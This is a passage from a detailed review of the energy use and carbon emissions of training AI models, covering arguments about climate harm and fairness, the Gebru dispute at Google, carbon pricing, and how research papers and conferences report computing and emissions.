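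The sample includes only about a quarter of the models in the database, which itself favours models that were influential or unusually capable. The estimates also assume that developers train in their own country, although many use data centres elsewhere. These problems affect individual figures more than the upward trend, which is also clear from the models with published emissions.

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million, while its power capacity grew about 9.5-fold, to 1.9 gigawatts. At 2023 efficiency, the same computing would have required 3.4 gigawatts. Efficiency therefore saved 1.5 gigawatts if OpenAI would have bought just as much computing anyway. If it would have bought only half as much without the better chips, it would have needed 1.7 gigawatts, so the better chips slightly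 increased its electricity use.

The growth seems to have come more from higher spending than from cheaper computing. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 per cent a year, while AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Cheaper computing may have attracted some of that investment by making AI products more profitable. This part would count as rebound, but nobody seems to have measured it.

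## Is the energy cost a good reason not to train large models?

Energy use is probably not a good reason to avoid training a single model that will have many users. Even by the highest estimate, training xAI's Grok 4 produced about four millionths of the world's annual energy-related emissions, and a standard estimate of the climate damage comes to about 1 per cent of what the training cost. The growth of AI computing as a whole is a more serious concern.

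Critics also object that training large models is unfair to the people climate change hurts most, and that researchers with little money can't afford to do it. Low emissions would not fully resolve either objection.

### Total harm to the climate

Strubell and colleagues set out the basic argument in 2019. The world must halve its carbon emissions within a decade to avoid a growing number of natural disasters. Many places still generate electricity from fossil fuels, and the equipment to produce and store clean electricity is limited. The energy used to train a network might therefore do more good heating a family's home.

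In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to large language models. They add that renewable energy also has an environmental impact, and that growing data centres take green electricity away from other uses. They conclude that, at this scale, environmental impact should be considered first.

The usual reply is that the emissions are small. Patterson and colleagues calculated in 2021 that training four of Google's large language models used less than 0.005 per cent of the energy the company used in 2019. Training GPT-3 emitted about as much as three full passenger jets flying from San Francisco to New York and back.

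Masley argues that comparisons with flights and cars are misleading, because training creates a product for hundreds of millions of people. He compares training with manufacturing instead. By his estimate, making a year's worth of iPhone 16s emitted about 12 million tonnes. Training GPT-4 emitted at most about 15,000 tonnes, less than half a day of iPhone production. He assumes 80,000 tonnes for a typical leading model today, which is about two and a half days of production (he writes three to four, which fits the top of his range). Several of the quotations he criticises still use the 2019 estimate of 626,000 pounds for architecture search, and one gives that figure for models like GPT-3.

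But a few famous training runs are a poor guide to total energy use. Patterson and colleagues reported the share of Google's energy that went to machine learning. In a Twitter thread, Strubell calculates that this share came to between 1.5 and 2.3 terawatt-hours in 2020, or about 3,000 to 4,400 times what the four models used. Training was the smaller part of this, but slides by Patterson (2023) still put it at almost 6 per cent of the company's energy. Masley also accepts that all AI training together may soon use whole percentage points of American electricity.

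The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated the effect of AI as a whole on emissions in *Power Hungry* (2025). It expects AI to add 1.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes by 2030, according to Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025). Energy-related emissions were 37.8 billion tonnes in 2024 alone. Under current policies, AI would increase emissions by 1.2 per cent, according to Modern Power Systems' *AI's economic gains outweigh carbon cost, says the IMF*. That is too little to determine the future of the climate, but it makes it harder for countries to achieve the steep cuts they have promised.

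Cleaner electricity could remove most of the harm without reducing training. Early reviewers of the 2021 paper objected that running a job in a green data centre pushes other work into dirtier ones. Patterson and colleagues reply that data centres have spare capacity and room to expand, that Google trains large models on separate machines, and that its long-term contracts pay for new wind and solar plants.

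They go too far when they write that the remaining carbon from training at Google has no impact "even today". Their reason is that Google buys as much renewable energy as its data centres use. Under the stricter hourly rule they apply in the same paper, training Meena still emitted 96 tonnes.

Developers do not always wait for clean power, as xAI's use of gas turbines shows. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) points out that Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that AI's energy demands would make them miss their climate targets.

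Varoquaux and colleagues are more worried about inference than about training. Inference still matters when deciding whether to train a model, because people can only use models that someone has trained. A company that trains a popular model should expect its use to cause emissions too, and anyone who counts the benefits of that use should also count those emissions.

### Cost out of proportion to the gain

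An activity can be wasteful even if its total emissions are small. Strubell and colleagues gave the example of the Evolved Transformer search, which improved the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 BLEU points and cost about $150,000 in computing. The argument assumes that the gain is nearly worthless and that the money and energy could have achieved more elsewhere.

The example is weaker than it looks because the search also found smaller networks that need less energy to train. Other projects achieved far more per tonne emitted. Patterson and colleagues cite GShard, a Google model that translates 100 languages into English. It scored 13.5 points higher on average than separate models for each language, and its training emitted 4.3 tonnes. That is about 0.3 tonnes per point, compared with 32 for the search, based on its corrected emissions of 3.2 tonnes. A point isn't worth the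 same in every language, and gains are easier where earlier translations were poor, but the difference is about a hundredfold, so one example can't prove much about large models in general.

Varoquaux and colleagues argue more broadly that performance on many tasks stops improving once models reach a certain size, and that it varies as much among models of similar size as between small and large ones. For data in tables, methods based on decision trees give better predictions than neural networks and are much faster. In a study of seizure prediction in people with epilepsy, simple statistical models did as well as deep learning. The travel company Booking.com found that improving a model's accuracy beyond a certain point brought the company no more value.

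This is good evidence against using a large model for every job, but weaker evidence against training one at all. The examples are mostly narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. The language-model agents described earlier can write and debug the code for a new neural network, which a decision tree cannot do. Masley says nobody knows how to create such capable models with much smaller training runs. But Varoquaux and colleagues are right that size is only one source of progress, as Anthropic's smaller-than-expected training runs in 2026 suggest.

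Masley mainly replies by dividing the training emissions by the number of users. GPT-4's 15,000 tonnes come to between 75 and 150 grams for each of ChatGPT's 100 to 200 million weekly users at the time. With 80,000 tonnes and 900 million users, each user's share is 89 grams, about half the emissions from making a CD.

This estimate leaves out most development work and assumes that people keep using the same model. If a company trains three such models a year, and the final runs take only a tenth of its research computing, each user's share rises to about 2.7 kilograms a year. Even that is less than 0.02 per cent of the average American's annual emissions, which Strubell and colleagues put at about 16 tonnes.

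Dividing emissions by the number of users works only for models with many users. The research project behind LISA, the sentence-analysis model described earlier, emitted 35.6 tonnes in six months, more than twice an average American's annual emissions. LISA had no mass market to spread those emissions across. Strubell and colleagues had a situation closer to this in mind in 2019, when they wrote that training probably made up a substantial part of many language researchers' emissions.

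An average also cannot show whether the next, larger model is worth training. For that, one has to compare the extra emissions with the improvement over the existing model. Economists put a price on such emissions with the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that one more tonne does worldwide. The IMF used $39 per tonne. The results below apply that price to emissions figures given earlier:

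| Work | CO2e (tonnes) | Climate damage at $39 per tonne | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search | 3.2 | $125 | About $150,000 |
| Typical leading model (Masley's assumption) | 80,000 | $3.1 million | – |
| Grok 4, highest estimate | 154,000 | $6.0 million | About $490 million |

Spread over 900 million users, $3.1 million in damage is about a third of a cent each, so a new model needs to be only very slightly better to make up for it. In both cases where the amount spent is known, the damage is a small fraction of it, and would still be at several times the IMF's carbon price. The argument about proportion is therefore mainly about money. A company that spends $490 million on a model evidently expects a return, but its profits would not prove that society gains.

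The IMF also compared costs and benefits for AI as a whole. It estimated that AI's extra emissions up to 2030 would cause $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion in damage, and expected AI to raise global economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. Annual world output is roughly $110 trillion, so half a point would add about $550 billion in the first year. Even a tenth of that growth would outweigh the estimated damage within two years.

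A comment article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the benefits "fuzzy at best" and says the harms are already plain. Estimates of the harm also vary. A 2026 working paper by the economist Muller, reported by AI World, puts the damage from American data centres at about $25 billion a year. Over five years, that is about twice the IMF's highest figure for the world, but Muller's figure covers all data-centre work, not only the growth caused by AI, and includes air pollution as well as carbon.

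### Injustice to those who suffer most

Adding up gains and losses in this way leaves out who receives them. Bender and colleagues object that the benefits of language models and the harm from their emissions go to different people. Climate change hurts the world's poorest communities first, while most language technology serves people who are already well off, such as those who can buy a smart speaker and speak a language or dialect it understands.

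Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. The researchers also argue that biased models do most harm to the same marginalised groups that suffer the environmental harm.

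Patterson and colleagues agree that the paper raises several legitimate issues, but reply that large models can help speakers of neglected languages most. GShard improved translation from languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, more than translation from Spanish. Google's translation models already handled billions of queries a year for each of many such languages, which together have two billion speakers. The emissions from training GShard come to about 0.002 grams per speaker, less than those from sending one text message. Google also used BERT to improve search results in languages such as Hindi.

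These examples contradict the claim that only speakers of English and other major languages gain, at least for translation and search. But they do not show that the people harmed by emissions also benefit from the models. A farmer whose fields flood may never use a translation program. Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* (2025) reports that the IMF accepts that the gains from AI will be uneven. A cost estimate in dollars can also make the harm look smaller than it is, because the loss of a poor family's home adds little to the total.

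But any one model does only minute harm to the Maldives, and the same objection applies to flights, phones and almost everything else that rich countries produce with fossil fuels. The objection is a strong argument for cutting emissions and compensating the people they harm. To be an argument against training in particular, it must also assume that large models do less good than other activities with similar emissions. Bender and colleagues argue this in the rest of their paper, where they describe problems such as bias and misleading text.

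### The dispute at Google

The paper led to a public conflict before it was published. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, began writing it in September 2020 with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper passed an internal review and was submitted to a conference. In late November, Google vice president Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names.

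Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave after a transition period. She also sent colleagues an email accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment at once. Kacholia wrote that parts of the email were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company maintains she resigned.

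Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published Gebru's email and one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. They give different accounts of the review:

| | Gebru | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She had told the public relations and policy staff before writing the paper, and they raised no objection for two months | Reviewers received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google requires two weeks |
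| Feedback | Her manager could only read her a confidential document, and she could not learn who had written it | A team from several departments reviewed the paper and told the authors why it was not good enough |
| Outcome | Google ordered her to retract the paper without any discussion | The paper "ignored too much relevant research" |

Both accounts of the notice may be true, since telling colleagues about a planned paper is different from giving them the finished text.

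Dean's main example of the missing research was about energy. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but "disregarded subsequent research showing much greater efficiencies". According to Simonite, he repeated the point so often that colleagues joked about putting his objection to "Parrots section three" on his tombstone. The conference accepted the paper, and many researchers thought missing citations were a reason to revise a paper, not to dismiss its author.

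The published version supports part of Dean's objection. Bender and colleagues write that "environmental impact scales with model size", and illustrate the growth in size with a table that includes GShard and GPT-3. Patterson and colleagues later reported that GShard had 3.5 times as many weights as GPT-3 but used about a fiftieth of the energy, because it activates only a small part of the network for each word. Bender and colleagues also repeat the 284-tonne figure for the Evolved Transformer search, and wrongly say that Strubell and colleagues trained that model themselves.

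The published version of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does discuss efficiency, including ways of shrinking models, tools for measuring energy use and calls to reward efficient research. It also explains that a model that takes more energy to train can be the better choice if it uses less energy afterwards. The draft that Google reviewed may have differed. The paper could not have cited the correction to the 284-tonne estimate, because Patterson and colleagues, including Dean, published it only in April 2021, about five months after Google asked for the retraction, though Google could have supplied the better figure itself.

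Simonite could not establish exactly who had decided to block the paper or why. Some employees believed that Google wanted to protect a technology with commercial potential, and others suspected a rivalry between teams. The energy estimate was at most one of several disagreements. Dean also criticised the paper's treatment of bias, and Gebru had already clashed with managers over how Google treated women and Black employees.

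Strubell says in the Twitter thread that Dean used "seemingly every opportunity" to attack the 2019 figure, and that it was inappropriate for senior researchers to pressure a junior one this way. Strubell accepts that the newer estimates are "technically more correct", but attributes this primarily to confidential Google data. That data explains only the smaller part of the correction, since the larger part followed from published details. Strubell's stronger complaint is that the dispute kept attention on an outdated estimate while companies were training and releasing much larger models.

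### Exclusion of researchers who cannot pay

Even if training a large model produced no emissions, most universities could not afford it. Strubell and colleagues see three harms. Researchers with good ideas but little computing power have to work on something else. Funding goes to groups that are already successful, which makes them more successful. And poorer groups have to rent computing power from cloud companies because they cannot afford to build their own systems.

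Developing LISA would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000 in rented computing. The electricity would have cost $9,870, so cheaper or cleaner power would have done little to reduce the total. Strubell and colleagues propose that governments build shared computing centres for academics. They calculate that buying the necessary hardware would cost $145,000, and other projects could use it afterwards.

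Prices have since risen far beyond this. Varoquaux and colleagues put the cost of training large models at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. They also describe how power is concentrated in a few companies. Three large cloud companies supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and as much as 80 to 90 per cent of the capital raised in early funding rounds goes back to cloud providers. Researchers who depend on these companies for computing have less reason to challenge the belief that bigger models are better.

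Patterson and colleagues largely agree that high costs exclude people, and say this is a reason to make training more efficient even if all the electricity were clean. They note that anyone can rent efficient cloud computers, and that Google gives some researchers free access to its chips. Large models can also reduce the need for training. GPT-3 could perform new tasks after seeing a few examples, while older models usually needed to be retrained for each one.

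That helps people who want to use a model, but not those who want to study how training works or try a different approach at full size. Only more computing power, or methods that need less of it, would help them. *Green AI*, a 2019 paper, calls for more efficient methods, arguing that an emphasis on efficiency would let more groups contribute.

People who oppose large models because of their emissions and people who want wider access to them may support opposite policies. A public computing centre, for example, would let more people train models but would probably increase total electricity use. Cheaper training might also increase it, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledge, although they consider that a better risk than continuing to use inefficient models.

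### Carbon prices instead of research norms

Many critics want researchers to change their own habits, for example by preferring efficient methods. Others think governments should charge for emissions, whatever causes them, and let developers decide whether a model is still worth training. Nobody would then have to judge whether a chatbot deserves electricity more than a steel mill does. In *Artificial intelligence underscores the need for carbon pricing*, energyprof argues that a carbon price gives producers and consumers the information they need to make better decisions.

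A carbon price also applies to companies that publish no papers and so have little reason to follow academic norms. At $39 per tonne, xAI would have paid about $6 million in tax on Grok 4's training, or 1.2 per cent of the training cost, which would almost certainly not have stopped the project. The tax would have added about 1.9 cents to each kilowatt-hour from gas and nothing to wind or solar power, so it would mainly have affected the choice of electricity. Even that effect might have been weak, because training on California's grid instead would have saved about $3.6 million in tax, and xAI might have been willing to pay that much to start sooner.

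Under a cap on emissions, the government issues a fixed number of permits, and power companies must hold one for each tonne they emit. If the cap is binding and covers the power station, an extra training run raises the price of permits but not total emissions, because someone else has to emit less. Training a smaller model saves money and electricity, but it doesn't reduce total emissions either, because someone else can use the spare permits.

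The difficulty is getting such policies adopted. Robert Bikel of Pepperdine University told the Taipei Times that a low tax would become just another business expense, while a high one would drive data centres to places with weaker rules, where they might emit more. The same comment article, which HeraldNet published as *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*, calls a global carbon tax the most efficient solution but places it deep in "political fantasyland". Local opposition has had more effect so far. It cancelled or delayed $64 billion of data-centre projects in two years, according to the research group Data Center Watch.

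Carbon prices also do not cover every cost. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the American environmental group NRDC, says that demand from data centres is raising wholesale electricity prices and that data centre owners should pay a share of grid costs. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, opposes restrictions that apply only to data centres. It argues that forecasts of data centre demand often count speculative and duplicate applications to connect to the grid, and that governments should make connection easier for every kind of project.

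Research norms still have some value without an adequate carbon price, because they need no legislation and efficient methods cut costs as well as emissions. But norms have the most influence over academics, whose training runs are usually small, and the least over the companies that emit the most.

### Where the sides part

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures of emissions. The average measure divides a grid's total emissions by the total electricity it generates. The marginal measure counts only the added emissions from power stations that produce more to meet the extra demand. On a very clean grid, a training run that uses 97 gigawatt-hours emits about 1,900 tonnes by the average measure, but about 48,000 tonnes by the marginal measure if gas-fired stations supply the extra electricity.

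Data from grid operators can show fairly well which power stations respond to a data centre's demand within hours or days. The effect over several years is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the data centre's electricity contracts lead to new wind and solar plants or only secure electricity that others would have used. Researchers can estimate this by comparing similar regions, but they cannot observe what would have happened without the data centre.

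A deeper disagreement is over what to compare training with. Strubell and colleagues compare it with heating a home, Masley with making phones, and Varoquaux and colleagues with using a smaller model. Researchers can test whether a smaller model would do a particular job equally well and measure how much each alternative emits, but these results cannot determine how much a better chatbot is worth compared with a warm home, or whether gains for some people justify harm to others.

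The sides also disagree about who should act. Studies could test whether efficiency norms change what researchers train, whether a carbon tax drives data centres abroad, and whether public computing centres help excluded groups. Whether a researcher has a duty to cut emissions when governments have not is a moral question that we can't settle by better estimating a model's footprint.

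## Should research papers report their energy use and be judged on it?

Research papers should state which chips their experiments ran on and for how long. This takes little effort, and it would have prevented most of the 88-fold error in the estimate for the Evolved Transformer search. The case for judging papers on their energy use is weaker. Doing so makes sense when several methods do the same job about equally well, but a general rule would discourage large experiments that save other people energy and give researchers a reason to understate their use.

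Leading conferences already ask authors about the computing they used, but seldom about energy or emissions. Authors often leave their answers out of the papers. In a review of one large conference in 2025, about 40 per cent of papers reported how much computing they used, and about 1 per cent mentioned the environment.

### Reporting and judging

Strubell and colleagues asked mainly for better reporting. They wanted developers of models that others will have to retrain to publish the training time, the computing required and the model's sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. Sensitivity matters because LISA needs 24 training jobs for a new dataset, while an equally accurate model that worked well with its default settings would need only one. The team also wanted researchers to report how long they had tuned the older methods in their comparisons, since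 a new method can score higher just because its developers tuned it more carefully.

*Green AI*, by Roy Schwartz and others at the Allen Institute for AI, proposes that reviewers should also judge efficiency. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75 to 90 per cent of those at each conference aimed mainly at better accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues use the name "Red AI" for research that in effect buys accuracy with massive computing, and describe the cost of a result $R$ like this:

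$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

$E$ is the computation needed to process one example, $D$ is the size of the training dataset and $H$ is the number of experiments. Doubling all three multiplies the computation behind a result by eight. Architecture search mostly increases $H$, and one example Schwartz and colleagues give is Zoph and Le's search, which trained 12,800 networks. Readers can't work out $H$ from a paper that gives only the final accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want authors to plot accuracy against the computing budget, so that readers can see whether a method outperforms others after ten trials or only after thousands. They describe efficient research as "a valuable option not an exclusive mandate", and accept that the field has learned a lot from work that uses large amounts of computation.

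Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints*, want every paper to end with a short carbon statement that covers all its experiments. They wrote software to generate these statements, but suggest they be "only used for awareness". Instead of penalties, they propose badges for papers that reduce their impact, for example by running a large job in a region with clean electricity. They point to the journal *Psychological Science*, where the share of articles reporting open data rose from 3 to 39 per cent in the year after it introduced badges.

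Patterson and colleagues support both proposals for models that need a lot of computing. In 2021 they asked researchers to publish energy use and emissions "when practical", and agreed that efficiency should count in deciding what to publish. They hoped researchers would then compete to lower energy use as well as raise accuracy. In a 2022 paper they asked again for emissions figures, also to encourage competition on more than quality.

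Researchers in automated machine learning, the wider field that includes architecture search, have made similar proposals. In their guide to best practices for architecture search, Lindauer and Hutter ask authors to report the time taken by the whole method, including tuning, not just the search phase. Tornede and colleagues later proposed a sustainability checklist for every paper on automated machine learning.

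### What each figure hides

*Green AI* recommends counting arithmetic operations, because the count is the same on any chip and in any country. Electricity use depends on the hardware, and emissions also depend on the local grid, so neither allows a fair comparison of methods tested in different places. The number of weights is also a poor guide to the amount of computation, since AlexNet, an early image network, has more weights than the later ResNet but needs far fewer operations.

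But counting operations is a poor way to compare the energy use of different architectures, which is what architecture search has to do. Henderson and colleagues ran a range of trained image classifiers 50,000 times each and measured the electricity they used. The number of operations explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in energy use across different architectures. It explained 99.9 per cent across larger and smaller versions of one architecture, so it is a good measure for comparing sizes of the same design.

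The reason is that some operations run slowly for the amount of arithmetic they involve. In MobileNet, an image network designed to need little arithmetic, one kind of filter accounts for 3 per cent of the multiplications and additions but 83 per cent of the training time, according to a study that Henderson and colleagues cite.

The Evolved Transformer shows how much the choice of measure matters. The table compares it with Transformer (big), trained to about the same accuracy, using measurements from Patterson and colleagues.

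| Saving measured in | On P100 GPUs | On second-generation TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 36% | 36% |
| Chip-hours | 9% | 23% |
| Electricity | 16% | 25% |

Someone who wanted to advertise the design could truthfully say that it needs 36 per cent less computing, and a critic with P100s could truthfully say that it saves 9 per cent of the time. Each of the common measures also leaves its own room for flattering results:

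| Measure | What it shows | What it hides | How to make it look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Amount of arithmetic, on any hardware | Slow operations, memory use, inefficient code | Use operations that count for little but run slowly |
| GPU-hours | Time on the chips and roughly the rental cost | How fast the chip is and how much power it uses | Switch to a faster chip |
| Kilowatt-hours | Electricity used | Whether a saving comes from the method or the chip | Count only the GPUs and ignore the rest of the server |
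| CO2e | Effect on the climate | Whether a saving comes from the method or the grid | Run the job on a clean grid, or subtract purchased clean electricity |

Moving a job to a cleaner grid is a legitimate way to cut its emissions. Henderson and colleagues calculate that the same job emits about 30 times as much in Estonia, which relied mainly on oil shale, as in Quebec, which has hydroelectric power. But the reduction comes from the grid, not the method, so a reader who adopts the method in Estonia will not get the same result. Emissions are the right measure of a project's effect on the climate, while operations, chip-hours and kilowatt-hours together are better for comparing methods.

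Authors can improve any of these figures by leaving out failed and preliminary runs.

### How accurate the calculators are

Researchers who cannot measure their electricity use can turn to an online calculator such as the ML Emissions Calculator, which estimates emissions from the type of chip, the running time and the cloud region. In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared the estimates of two calculators with their own gross figures for the models in their paper. They gave each comparison as a ratio, with 1 meaning that the calculator matched their figure.

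| Calculator | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Emissions Calculator | 0.53 | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Green Algorithms | 0.91 | 2.42 | 1.48 |

If a job emitted 100 tonnes, the first calculator could have shown from 53 to 164 tonnes and the second from 91 to 242. Results also depend on how people use the tool. The paper that introduced Green Algorithms gave 164 tonnes for Google's chatbot Meena, while the calculator gave 85 tonnes for training it in a Google data centre in Virginia. Google's own figure was 96 tonnes.

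The ML Emissions Calculator's errors roughly cancelled out on average, so it may be good enough for estimating the total emissions of many projects, but it is much less suitable for ranking two papers. If the largest errors fell in opposite directions, one job could emit three times as much as another and appear to emit the same amount. Comparing two papers that used the same chips in the same region would be more reliable, because they would share most of the error.

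These tests covered only a few models. The ML Emissions Calculator has since adopted the power measurements from Patterson and colleagues for two types of TPU. Neither calculator subtracted purchased clean electricity, though doing so can make net emissions up to ten times lower.

Even the largest of these errors is small beside the one in the 2019 estimate. If the paper on the Evolved Transformer had given the search's 32,600 TPU-hours, an outsider could have used the chip's rated power and averages for the data centre and the grid to estimate emissions of about 6 tonnes, twice the corrected figure. The paper would also have needed to give the chip's power, which Google had not published in 2019. Readers can correct a rough power figure later more easily than a wrong account of what ran.

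### What conferences ask for

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, whose organisers decide what authors must disclose. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a checklist in 2021 and rejects papers without one before review. Under the 2026 version, authors should report the type of processor, the memory and the running time for each experiment. They should also estimate the total computing used and disclose whether the whole project used more than the experiments in the paper, for example on failed runs. The question about computing does not mention electricity or emissions. Authors may answer "no" to it, which is generally not a reason for rejection.

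In its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which applies to the main conferences on language processing, ACL Rolling Review asks authors to report model size, hardware and the total computing budget, for example in GPU-hours. The budget should cover all experiments, "not just the final runs", and an estimate is better than nothing, according to the guidelines. Authors must also describe how they chose their hyperparameters, including attempts that did not lead to the best result. This is close to what Strubell and colleagues wanted, although the checklist does not include a measure of sensitivity.

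This checklist mentions the environment only as one example of a risk that authors might discuss. An earlier version, the *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), at least accepted an estimate of energy use in place of GPU-hours or running time. A justified "no" is acceptable here too, but organisers may reject a paper whose checklist is misleading. Since EMNLP 2025, they have also published the completed checklists with the accepted papers, as announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), so other researchers can check the answers against their own experience of running the same method.

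Checklists seem to have some effect. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the language-processing checklist and found that authors reported more information about efficiency after the checklist was introduced.

In 2026 CVPR, the leading conference on computer vision, required every author to submit a form about GPU and CPU use, training time and efficiency. Only a separate committee saw the forms, and the answers could not affect acceptance. CVPR also offered awards for exceptional efficiency and transparency. According to AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*, the committee's chairs included Emma Strubell, Roy Schwartz and Sasha Luccioni, who had all called in their own papers for better reporting.

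This arrangement gives authors little reason to understate how much computing they used, except perhaps to win an award. But the form includes only a paper's primary experiments, so it misses much of the development work that the language-processing checklist covers.

### What papers actually report

Henderson and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, before the conference had its checklist. Of these, 45 measured running time, 46 named the hardware, one measured energy, and none gave emissions.

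McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, examined all 5,285 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. About 40 per cent reported in some form how much computing they used, and about 1 per cent, or roughly 50 papers, mentioned sustainability or environmental impact. Those 50 or so papers had no common way of reporting it.

McGinness and colleagues used a language model to read and label the papers. To choose one, they gave 200 random papers to eight models, with the same list of mostly yes-or-no questions. The questions included whether the paper reported the computing cost of its methods and whether it discussed its carbon footprint or other environmental effects. The five strongest models gave the same answers at least 90 per cent of the time, so the researchers chose the smallest of the five, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to label the remaining papers.

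They do not describe any comparison with labels from human readers. Models can agree and still make the same mistakes, such as counting a passing remark about speed as a computing cost. The 40 per cent figure is therefore approximate. It also appears to be a share of all papers, including theoretical ones without experiments, so the share among experimental papers is probably higher. Even if the 1 per cent figure were wrong by half in either direction, such statements would still be very rare.

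The two reviews show no clear improvement between 2019 and 2025. They used different criteria, so the slightly lower figure for computing in 2025 is not evidence of a decline. The rise in environmental statements from none to 1 per cent isn't evidence of progress either, because if 1 per cent of papers contained such a statement, a random sample of 100 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

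Voluntary reporting has done no better on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. In 2022 the site added a field where developers can enter a model's training emissions. According to Wang and colleagues, fewer than 0.2 per cent of repositories use it. Castaño had already found in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) that the share of models with emissions data had stopped growing.

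Some researchers do study AI's energy use and emissions. *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (2023) found 98 peer-reviewed studies of efficient or low-carbon methods, with strong growth since 2020. *Counting Carbon* (Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia, 2023) surveyed the emissions of 95 models and proposed a central database for such figures. But people who study emissions are a small part of the field, and everyone else has little reason to report theirs when reporting is optional.

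### Choosing the smallest adequate model

Authors often claim that their method is "state of the art", meaning that it beats every earlier result on some test. McGinness and colleagues want them to be equally proud of finding the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". The rule starts with the most accurate model and accepts every other model whose accuracy is close enough:

$$A_{\text{best}} - A_i \le \sqrt{(\Delta A_{\text{best}})^2 + (\Delta A_i)^2}$$

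$A_i$ is the accuracy of model $i$ and $\Delta A_i$ is the uncertainty in that accuracy. From the accepted models, the rule picks the one that costs least to run. The following example uses invented numbers:

| Model | Accuracy | Emissions per test | Gap to the best | Largest gap allowed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 91.0 ± 0.8% | 500 g | – | – | Yes |
| Medium | 90.2 ± 0.6% | 120 g | 0.8 | 1.0 | Yes |
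| Small | 88.8 ± 0.9% | 30 g | 2.2 | 1.2 | No |

For the medium model, the largest gap allowed is the square root of 0.8² + 0.6², which is 1.0 points. The model is 0.8 points behind, so it qualifies under the rule and is chosen over the large one, cutting emissions by 76 per cent. The small model is too far behind to qualify.

The rule is easy to apply, but its result depends on how carefully people test the models. If a smaller test doubled all the uncertainties, the rule would allow a gap of up to 2.4 points and choose the small model. Researchers who wanted a small model to win could therefore test it less thoroughly. The result also depends on the choice of cut-off. An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level allows a gap about twice as large, so it would also accept the small model.

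The rule also gives the same result no matter how much accuracy the job requires. A hospital might need every point of accuracy, while a photo app might work well with a model ten points behind the best.

A competition at NeurIPS in 2020 used a simpler version of the idea. Programs had to translate plain English into Bash commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021) describes one prize for accuracy and another for the most energy-efficient of the five most accurate programs, a rule that kept a useless program from winning by using almost no electricity. The organisers measured the energy themselves with Henderson and colleagues' software, so competitors could not misreport their consumption.

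Without such a safeguard, efficiency scores can reward bad models. Suppose a network reaches 80 per cent accuracy after emitting 10 grams of CO2 and 90 per cent after 40 grams. It has emitted 0.13 grams per percentage point at the first stage and 0.44 at the second, so the score is best if training stops early. To avoid this, McGinness and colleagues fit a curve to the whole training run:

$$A = A_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-k(t - t_0)}\right)$$

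Here $t$ is the CO2 emitted so far, $A_{\max}$ is the accuracy the model would eventually reach, and $t_0$ shifts the curve to fit the start of training. A larger $k$ means the model approaches its limit with lower emissions. If $k$ is 0.1 per gram, the gap between the model's current accuracy and $A_{\max}$ halves with every 7 grams of CO2 emitted. A poor model can approach a low limit very quickly, so $k$ means little without $A_{\max}$.

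McGinness and colleagues tested the score on six models and three small tasks, and on each task the models with higher $k$ emitted less. A more complicated curve fitted most of the runs better, but the team prefers $k$ because a single number is easier to compare. Nobody yet knows whether the score works for large models.

### Effort and false precision

One objection to compulsory reporting is that it takes work. Henderson and colleagues suspected that this was partly why so few papers reported energy use, and their software needs only three extra lines of code. However, it does not work on computers that stop ordinary users from reading the power sensors, or on some cloud providers' own chips, which cannot report their power. CVPR acknowledged in a clarification that some authors might have little time to collect detailed data, but kept its form compulsory.

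Measuring kilowatt-hours takes effort, which is a good argument against requiring it of everyone. Requiring chip types and hours would add little work, since most researchers can find both in their job logs or on their bill.

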